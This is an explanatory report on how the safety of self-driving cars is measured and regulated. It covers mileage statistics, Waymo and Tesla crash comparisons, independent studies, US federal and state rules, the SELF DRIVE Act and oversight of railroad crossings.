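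According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft guidance for applying the rules also covers confirmatory testing. These tests could check the simulator independently if the authority chose the cases itself. For example, it could pick 30 crossing approaches, have the manufacturer submit its simulated results in advance, and then run the same approaches on a track. If all 30 matched, the authority could be 95% confident that the simulator was wrong in fewer than about 10% of similar cases. Thirty tests would be enough to expose a poor simulator, but far too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000.

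Outside researchers can examine tools that developers have made public. Li and colleagues have released their code, and NVIDIA has released the code and the trained model for OmniDreams. Waymo's World Model is an internal tool, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes or on an authority with access to its results.

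## What do miles on public roads prove?

Driving on public roads avoids the simulation-to-reality gap, because the traffic, light and weather are real. But serious crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles can leave a lot of doubt about how safe the vehicles are, and the amount of doubt depends on the kind of crash.

### The rule of three

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

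*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known use of this argument. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before release.

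The current death rate is almost the same. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The required distance is therefore about 272 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles nearly match that, and its fleet now covers the same distance in about 16 months. But the rule of three applies only if nobody has died, and a single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles. Waymo publishes its crash data on a web page called *Safety Impact*, which has no separate figure for deaths because the company considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

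Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars had the same death rate as human-driven ones, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths expected over that distance. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week.

The rule also assumes that every mile is equally relevant. Waymo changes its software often, so 200 million miles driven on old versions provide little evidence about whether last week's release introduced a fault.

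The rule also leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove those miles. A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the engineers' earlier confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that the car's death rate is half the human rate, with a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be 98% sure that the rate is the lower one. But the original 90% has to come from tests and simulations, so any mistake in those also affects the 98%.

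### Why crossings need billions of miles

US railroad crossings had about 2,272 collisions in 2025, according to Operation Lifesaver. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles that year, so there was one crossing collision per 1.46 billion miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 4.4 billion miles without a crossing collision to show that it was no worse than average. Waymo would need 21 years to do that at 4 million miles a week. There were 268 deaths at crossings in 2025, so a fleet would have to drive about 37 billion miles without one to show the same for deaths.

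None of the crossing failures described earlier involved a collision between a Waymo and a train. That is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that collided with trains at the average human rate would have an 83% chance of no collisions in 271 million miles. At five times that rate, the chance would still be 40%. The lack of collisions rules out only rates more than about 16 times the human average, with 95% confidence.

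The human average is also a rough benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeway miles, where there are no crossings, and miles on rural roads unlike those Waymo uses.

Teslas with FSD probably drive enough miles for a better estimate. If they cover 17.4 billion miles a year, as in the earlier example, they would have about 12 crossing collisions a year at the average rate. If they had fewer, that could be due to the supervising drivers as well as the software.

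### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Less serious crashes happen often enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

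It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

The table gives the results through June 2026. The ranges are calculated as if the human rates were exact, and reflect only chance variation in the numbers of Waymo crashes, which were about 3, 80 and 183 respectively.

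| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, but an error in the human rates could change its size. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%.

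Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo.

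The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. Waymo's *New Study* (2025), a summary of a journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The June 2026 figures, which cover almost five times the distance, are 93% and 96%.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies have to report many minor incidents that a human driver would not. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the company's written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 22% met or might have met that standard.

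Waymo had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. That works out to 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance in Waymo's 64 crashes, the plausible range for that difference is about 60–76%.

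The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the four-city human rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer Waymo crash would greatly change the result.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo's data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS also counted crashes with only property damage. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction IIHS found may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable to police. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, the human crash rate there would look too low.

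IIHS's analysis is independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data and the companies' own accounts of crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify such accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only 7 of them. The accounts also often omitted police involvement. Even if IIHS had missed half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, however, the company's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

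Jang also compared the mix of crash types. This comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish any. Among rear-end crashes severe enough to compare, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. This supports Waymo's claim that its cars rarely cause rear-end crashes, although it does not show how often such crashes happen per mile.

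Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If robotaxis often caused such crashes by braking unexpectedly, that rate should have been higher.

### How fair is the comparison?

A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passenger. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless-car crashes. In the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving automated cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the automated car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated cars and human drivers.

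Empty seats weaken the injury comparison as a measure of how well the software drives, although fewer injuries are still a real benefit. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflates are also down by 82%. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop in injuries.

Empty driving also reduces the benefit per passenger mile. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile it carries someone. An 82% reduction per mile then becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile.

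The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Streetsblog USA considers it too low a standard. Waymo says it measures its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to about 90%, and its reduction in injury crashes of any severity would fall from 82% to 64%.

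The effect of newer cars is easier to estimate. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of 2018 to 2021 models. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage in these data.

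The comparison covers only surface streets in the places where Waymo operates, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways, in snow or in cities the company has not mapped. It also counts only crashes. Streetsblog USA notes that IIHS's study likewise leaves out incidents in which Waymos passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

Overall, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on these streets is strong. The exact percentage is less certain.

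### Why researchers dispute Tesla's figures

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. The company has since reduced the figure to about seven times. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 said it amounted to misleading marketing.

The clearest error is in how Tesla defined a crash. It counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

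Benedetti does not think FSD is three times safer either, because other problems remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars often have automatic emergency braking. The age difference probably matters less than the airbag error, since Swiss Re's figures imply that drivers of newer cars had roughly 15–20% fewer claims than average, although the effect on airbag crashes may differ.

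The choice of roads can have a larger effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on city streets, with or without FSD. If 80% of FSD miles are on highways, the FSD rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8. If only 30% of other miles are on highways, the rate without FSD is 1.55. FSD then looks almost twice as safe even though it makes no difference on either kind of road. Reuters reports that Tesla's data show people use FSD mostly on highways.

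Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of the difference in vehicle age, but not the difference in road type. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance on in the third quarter of 2025, and about one per 963,000 miles without it. Those figures include Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways. In November 2025, Tesla improved its FSD figures by removing Autopilot from them.

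Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about these problems in June 2026. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) mostly repeats Reuters' findings, so it does not independently confirm them. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company may receive no automatic record of the crash.

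Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The published figures cannot show whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous. Tesla could make them much more useful by publishing the number of crashes and miles driven with FSD on and off, separated by road type and using the same definition of a crash. Even then, the figures would measure the safety of FSD with a human supervising it.

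### What is known about Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have a much worse reported crash record than its customers' cars. Fortune reported in February 2026 that it was four to eight times worse than human drivers'. The fleet was small, and the figure doesn't measure fully driverless driving because many of the cars had human safety monitors aboard.

The result also depends heavily on which crashes count. IIHS found that only 22% of the crashes it reviewed were serious enough for a person to report to the police. If the same share of Tesla's crashes were that serious, counting only those would reduce a crash rate of eight times the human police-reported rate to less than twice that rate.

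Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 2 million miles without a driver by the end of September 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about six or seven injury crashes, based on Waymo's estimate for Austin, and Waymo's cars would have about one. That is enough miles to show roughly whether Tesla's injury crash rate is closer to that of human drivers or Waymo's cars, but not enough to measure its rate of serious injuries or deaths.

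The larger obstacle is the lack of disclosure. Senator Markey's office says that Tesla is the only company that regularly removes the details of its FSD crashes from the public federal data. Without written accounts of the crashes, outside researchers cannot use IIHS's method to separate a minor scrape from a crash that police would record.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous fault

Rare situations contribute so little to a fleet's overall crash rate that even a very high failure rate in them barely changes the total. Suppose a fleet has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, as IIHS found for Waymo. That is 1.30 per million miles instead of 4.06. Human drivers collide with trains at crossings about 0.0007 times per million miles. If the fleet did so 100 times as often as human drivers do, its total would rise by 0.07, to 1.37, which is still 66% lower than the human rate.

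Crossings make up a larger share of deaths than of crashes, because collisions there are so often fatal, but they still account for only about 0.7% of US road deaths. If a fleet had 100 times as many deaths as human drivers at crossings and 90% fewer everywhere else, it would still have about 17% fewer overall.

Breaking crashes down by type helps only if the categories are narrow enough. Waymo's 11 crash types separate intersection crashes from rear-end collisions, but none is specific to railroad crossings. They also leave out incidents in which a Waymo passes a school bus that is loading passengers but doesn't hit anyone.

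A good average safety record is still a reason to allow a robotaxi service. If robotaxis replace human drivers and fewer people get hurt, that is a benefit even if the cars have a serious fault at crossings. But the company can keep most of that benefit while it fixes the fault or routes its cars around crossings, so a good average does not justify leaving a known danger in place.

### What to count instead

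Counting how often the cars meet each situation would make failures much easier to measure. Suppose Waymo wants to show that its cars fail to stop for flashing crossing lights less than once in 1,000 times. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 encounters with no failures. If the lights are flashing on one in 108 trips over a crossing, as in the earlier example, the cars would need to make 324,000 such trips. If each car crosses a railway once every 20 miles (an illustrative figure), that is about 6.5 million miles, which the fleet would drive in about 11 days, compared with 21 years if Waymo waited for collisions.

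The company would have to count every encounter, including those where the software missed the lights. It could use the map to find each crossing, then have people check a sample of the recordings. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would be only a first step, since a large fleet would still make many mistakes.

Near misses are more common than collisions and can show how close a car came to crashing. At a crossing, a company could record how many seconds passed between the car clearing the tracks and the train arriving. For a Level 2 car, it could also count the times a driver had to brake.

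Tesla already collects some of this information. Former employees told Reuters that one team reviewed near misses with pedestrians, and that screens in a Utah office showed how far FSD drove between driver interventions. One said the distance rose and fell without consistent improvement. Tesla began a project on railroad crossings after news reports that FSD had failed to stop at them. A regular count of failures by situation could have exposed the problem before journalists did.

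**Traffic violations** can reveal a fault even if nobody comes close to a crash, and the evidence can come from outside the company. Austin's school-bus cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymos, which would be alarming if the cars had met 200 loading buses but much less so if they had met 20,000. The cameras also record human drivers, so the district could compare their rate of illegal passes with Waymo's if someone counted how often each met a loading bus.

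In their letter, Markey and Blumenthal ask NHTSA to collect mileage, road type, traffic violations, unplanned stops and incidents involving school buses. This would be a large improvement, but they do not ask for companies to count how often their cars meet each situation. Mileage alone would not give a failure rate around school buses, because a car can drive thousands of miles at night without passing one.

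In structured tests, testers can report the result for each scenario separately, as Liu and colleagues did for Autoware, so a good score for merging cannot make up for a failure with pedestrians. Road data can show whether the tests were hard enough. If a car passes 100 crossing tests on a test track but misses the lights at one real crossing in 50, the testers have probably left out an important condition.

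## What does US law require before a car drives itself?

Federal law does not require a company to pass any of the tests described so far before its software drives on public roads. The federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also drives it, so it does not fit clearly under either authority. California requires permits, while Texas and Arizona rely mostly on companies' own statements. None of these governments specifically asks for evidence that a car can handle a railroad crossing.

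### Federal standards and self-certification

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards and can sell it without prior approval. NHTSA tests some models afterwards and can act if it finds a defect.

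No standard covers how well software drives. When NHTSA proposed changes to the brake standard in June 2026, it treated whether a car brakes at the right moment as "an independent question" about the automated driving system, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. The brake standard doesn't address that question, so a car can comply by stopping within the required distance on a test track even if its software would never brake for a lowered crossing gate.

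A teenager has to pass a written test and a road test before driving alone, and state driving manuals explain what to do at a railroad crossing. Automated driving software does not have to pass a comparable federal test, and neither does Level 2 software such as Tesla's FSD. Tesla can therefore send a new version of FSD to its customers' cars without federal approval. After investigating two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA regulate those systems. NHTSA had not responded by the end of June.

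### Vehicles without a steering wheel

Waymo's robotaxis have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet standards written for human drivers. Zoox's have neither, and in September 2025 the company applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. It already had a demonstration exemption, but that did not allow it to charge for rides. For a commercial exemption, NHTSA must generally find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies and that the exemption is in the public interest. Inside Global Tech reports that many industry and disability groups supported Zoox's application and that labour unions were among its critics.

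NHTSA has since approved it, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The maximum total of 5,000 is a quarter of the fleet Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. NHTSA is also letting companies seek exemptions for vehicles they have already built. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it asked for comments on how to handle applications.

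NHTSA studied how 81 of its standards apply to automated vehicles, and in 2026 it began proposing amendments, a larger change that would make many exemptions unnecessary. A vehicle without manual controls would no longer need a gear display, windscreen wipers or a brake pedal, though it would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA plans similar changes for mirrors, lights, dashboard controls and stability control.

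These changes are sensible, since a windshield wiper doesn't help a car whose cameras are on the roof. But NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, and could in principle require an applicant to show that its cars stop at railroad crossings. If the changes let a company meet every standard without an exemption, NHTSA would lose that chance to set conditions before the cars went into service.

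### Plans for a federal driving standard

NHTSA says it has begun work on the first performance standards for automated driving. The standards are meant to set new requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation repeated the promise in its national strategy of September 3, 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The strategy creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

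A binding standard is probably years away. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather the data for one. The agency also has to write the standard in objective terms, so that every tester who follows the procedure gets the same result. That is much harder to do for good judgement than for stopping distance.

A crossing test could meet this requirement. For example, a car could approach at 35 mph, with the warning lights starting when it is 60 metres from the stop line. To pass, it would have to stop before the line in all ten runs. But a car that failed one approach in ten on average would still pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a developer could tune its software to that one layout. Such a standard would catch bad systems, but passing it would not show that a car was safe.

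Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance to developers for the first time since 2017, including advice on remote assistance and emergency crews. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates said a voluntary programme was not enough. The United States supported the UN rules of June 2026, but they have no legal force there unless NHTSA adopts them through its own rulemaking.

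### What companies have to report

The main federal duty begins after a crash. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires dozens of named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes once a month, but only for automated driving systems and only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car was towed.

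NHTSA still acts on the reports. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas, after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage.

But the order leaves out most of the crossing failures described earlier. If a Tesla with FSD engaged breaks through a crossing gate, Tesla does not have to report it unless someone goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates or the crash has another serious result. Waymo would have to report the same collision if the damage exceeded $1,000. Neither company has to report a car that stops on the tracks and drives off before the train arrives, or one whose driver brakes in time.

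### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would prohibit manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or putting one into interstate commerce, without a safety case. The law firm Sidley writes in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the bill would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

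The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis, and the criteria for judging performance. The manufacturer would choose those criteria and certify the result. NHTSA would receive the document only on request, and the bill does not require an independent assessor.

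The Transportation Secretary would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of a system. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the only stated consequence would be having to explain why in a report to Congress. The basic duty to have a safety case would apply even without the standard.

The bill's list of required competencies says that a system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, "including emergency vehicles, emergency personnel, and school buses," and be able to follow traffic law. The list doesn't mention railroad crossings, but its general wording covers them, because a train is a relevant object and traffic law requires cars to stop for crossing lights. However, a company could comply by writing a few sentences about traffic signals in general.

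A drafting error weakens even this. The bill requires a safety case to explain how the vehicle meets the competencies "listed in paragraph (5)", but they are in paragraph (4), and paragraph (5) concerns a report to Congress. The reference was correct in the January 2026 discussion draft, which had an extra paragraph before the list. That paragraph listed optional contents for a safety case, including how the company checks software updates for new risks and monitors near misses. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a software update, so this optional material could have been among the most useful parts of a safety case.

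**Manual controls and exemptions.** Under the bill, federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a vehicle that only software drives. Passengers would need a way to order the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition "safely." That word matters on a railway track, where the car should clear the tracks before carrying out the order. The bill keeps the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, but it would let more companies test vehicles that don't meet the standards. The Secretary could allow those companies to carry paying passengers during the tests.

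**Crash data.** A national repository would replace the Standing General Order for automated driving systems. The order would still apply to Level 2.

| | Standing General Order | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | 5 days | 30 days after the crash, or 10 days after the company learns of it, whichever is later |
| Minor crashes of automated systems | Monthly, above $1,000 in damage | No report |
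| Miles driven | No report | Every three months, for five years |

Mileage reports would be useful because outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies that publish nothing. However, the bill does not require separate figures for different situations, so the reports would show little about crossings or school buses. The slower deadline is a drawback because a regulator who learns of a crash after 30 days may be too late to prevent the next one. Waymo's first two groups of freeway incidents, for example, came only eight days apart.

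**State rules.** A state could not ban the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. It also could not require its own reports of the crashes in the repository. States would keep control of traffic law, registration, safety inspections, congestion and insurance. The January draft had no such list.

It is unclear whether California could still require an operating permit. Requiring a permit to run robotaxis does not ban the sale of cars, and Waymo does not sell its cars. But a company could argue that refusing it a permit prohibits it "in part" from introducing its vehicles into interstate commerce. Sidley expects the bill to raise key legal questions and have major implications for states and cities.

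### The arguments over the bill

Supporters want one national rule. The bill's stated purposes include American leadership, safer roads, better access to transport and jobs, and NHTSA says a patchwork of regulations has held back innovation. The argument is stronger for the vehicle's design than for how it operates, because building a different car for each state would be wasteful, while software can adapt to local rules as human drivers already do.

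Critics, including the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, object to letting manufacturers judge their own safety and to limiting states' powers before a federal driving standard exists. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety groups say automation could bring benefits but generally want more testing and stricter evaluation first.

The bill would improve on current federal law, which requires no safety case. But it would take some powers from states too early, once a manufacturer had written a safety case, even if nobody at NHTSA had read it. Congress could fix this by delaying the limits on states until NHTSA has a standard and has used it to review the manufacturer's safety case.

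The bill also would not affect Level 2 systems, because it covers only Levels 3 to 5. Most of the crossing failures on record involve Teslas whose owners were supervising FSD. The bill would cover their cars only when Tesla began to sell software that drives without supervision.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it died in the Senate. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, released the new draft in January 2026. Latta introduced the bill on February 5, and a subcommittee advanced it five days later by 12 votes to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). In June, WTFVote's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest action.

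It could pass as part of a larger transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, but the version a House committee approved in May does not contain it. That version includes the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2026), and would let federal rules override certain state rules for driverless trucks. It does not require NHTSA to write a similar framework for cars, which are another committee's responsibility. The truck provisions have far broader support, since the committee approved the whole bill 62 to 2, as AASHTO Journal's *House T&I Approves Transportation Reauthorization Bill* reports.

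Congress did not finish the funding bill before the old law expired, so it extended that law to December 11, 2026. The extension passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026) reports that BUILD America 250 was still under consideration in mid-September. If the SELF DRIVE Act has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

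A companion bill, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026*, also went before the U.S. Congress on February 5. It would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request.

### What states require

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

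Companies applying for a driverless permit certify that their cars can follow the state's traffic laws within their operational design domain. Those laws include the rules for railroad crossings, but the companies do not have to pass a state driving test or submit separate results for crossings.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, which can consider it when reviewing the permit, but the notice carries no fine. An officer who sees a robotaxi ignore flashing crossing lights can now create an official record even if nothing is damaged. The same rules cover emergency scenes. As part of a wider revision proposed in 2025, the DMV also sought safety cases,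 minimum test mileages, reports of cars stuck in the road, and permits for driverless heavy trucks.

Texas long let companies operate without a state permit. Under a 2025 law that the state began to enforce in late May 2026, driverless commercial services need authorisation from the Texas DMV. The company has to state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. It also has to give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend a company that endangers the public, but it does not test the vehicles' driving before authorising the service. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane in Houston that March.

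Arizona requires even less. A company must file similar statements and a plan for police with the state before it runs cars without drivers, but it does not need separate permits for testing and deployment, as it would in California.

There is no good evidence that California's permits have made robotaxis crash less. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in both Arizona and California. The permits did give California a quick way to take the cars off its freeways in November, and reliable ride counts exist because of the state's reporting rules.

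Driverless trucks have led several states to reconsider what they require. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to deployment. *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the federal strategy calls for national truck rules and freight corridors that cross state lines.

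### What cities can do

Cities have little power over automated driving. Texas law prevents them from regulating it, and in California the state issues the permits. A city can still manage its streets and kerbs, and its police can send noncompliance notices.

San Diego is an example of why local officials want more control over robotaxis. Its Metropolitan Transit System runs the trolleys and licenses taxis, but it cannot license robotaxis like the one that stopped on its tracks in November 2026. A 2024 state bill to let California cities regulate robotaxi services failed.

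San Francisco has taken its complaints about Waymo to the federal government, after July 4 traffic jams and failures during power cuts increased public scrutiny there (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). City leaders support a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards for how automated vehicles behave around emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

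Local officials know which crossings flood, which trolley gates stay down long and where queues reach the tracks. But a robotaxi can pass through several cities in one trip, and a separate permit for each would be hard to manage. The state could keep issuing the permits but require companies to consult the local rail operator before they open a route over its tracks. It could also let the rail operator's control room close a crossing to robotaxis electronically, a power that California currently gives to emergency officials.

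### Who is responsible for a railroad crossing

At least five kinds of authority share responsibility for a crossing.

| Authority | What it controls | What it requires of an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Administration | How railroads maintain and test lights and gates | Nothing |
| Federal Highway Administration | National standards for signs, markings and signals | Nothing |
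| State road and utility agencies | Which warning devices each crossing gets | Nothing |
| NHTSA | The vehicle and its defects | No crossing test |
| State legislatures, DMVs and police | Traffic law and permits | Obey the law; some states also require a company's statement that its cars can |

Each agency has dealt with part of the problem. The Federal Railroad Administration paid for the 2018 study of automated vehicles at crossings and the 2020 radio-warning trials, but it regulates railroads and has no authority to approve cars. The Federal Highway Administration's current manual of signs and signals has a section on automated vehicles. The section advises road authorities on making crossings easier for software to read, but it does not require the software to be able to read them.

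California's Public Utilities Commission oversees the safety of railroad crossings and trolley systems, and also decides which robotaxis may carry passengers. It could therefore ask a robotaxi company to list the crossings in its service area and report test results for each type, without waiting for another agency. NHTSA could do something similar nationwide by adding crossings to its new guidance, although companies would be free to ignore it.

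### Buses and trucks that have to stop at every crossing

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial trucks and buses, requires buses carrying passengers and trucks carrying certain hazardous loads to stop at railroad crossings even when no train is coming. The driver must stop between 15 and 50 feet (4.6 to 15 metres) from the tracks, look and listen in both directions, and cross only after making sure that no train is approaching. Drivers don't have to stop at some crossings, such as those where a police officer is directing traffic or a traffic light is green. Another FMCSA rule forbids all commercial drivers from entering a crossing without enough room to get all the way across.

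FMCSA wrote these rules for human drivers. Since 2018 the Department of Transportation has said that "driver" can include an automated system, so a driverless tanker would presumably have to stop too. But no rule explains what counts as looking and listening. A truck without microphones cannot hear a train, and one with short-range sensors may not be able to detect it from far enough away. The 22-metre truck in the earlier example needs about 11 seconds to clear the tracks, and in that time a 55 mph train covers nearly 280 metres. At a passive crossing, the truck would have to detect a train at least that far away in both directions. FMCSA does not require a developer to show that its truck can do this.

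BUILD America 250 would require a human aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, Inside Global Tech reports. That person could check the tracks at railroad crossings, but a driverless city bus could still run with nobody on board to do so.

In 2025 FMCSA also proposed to drop the required stop at crossings with lights or gates when the warning is not active. This would save human drivers time at little risk, but for software it would remove a useful safeguard against broken lights. If FMCSA adopts the change, it could keep the required stop for driverless vehicles until developers show that the vehicles can detect a train without relying on the lights.

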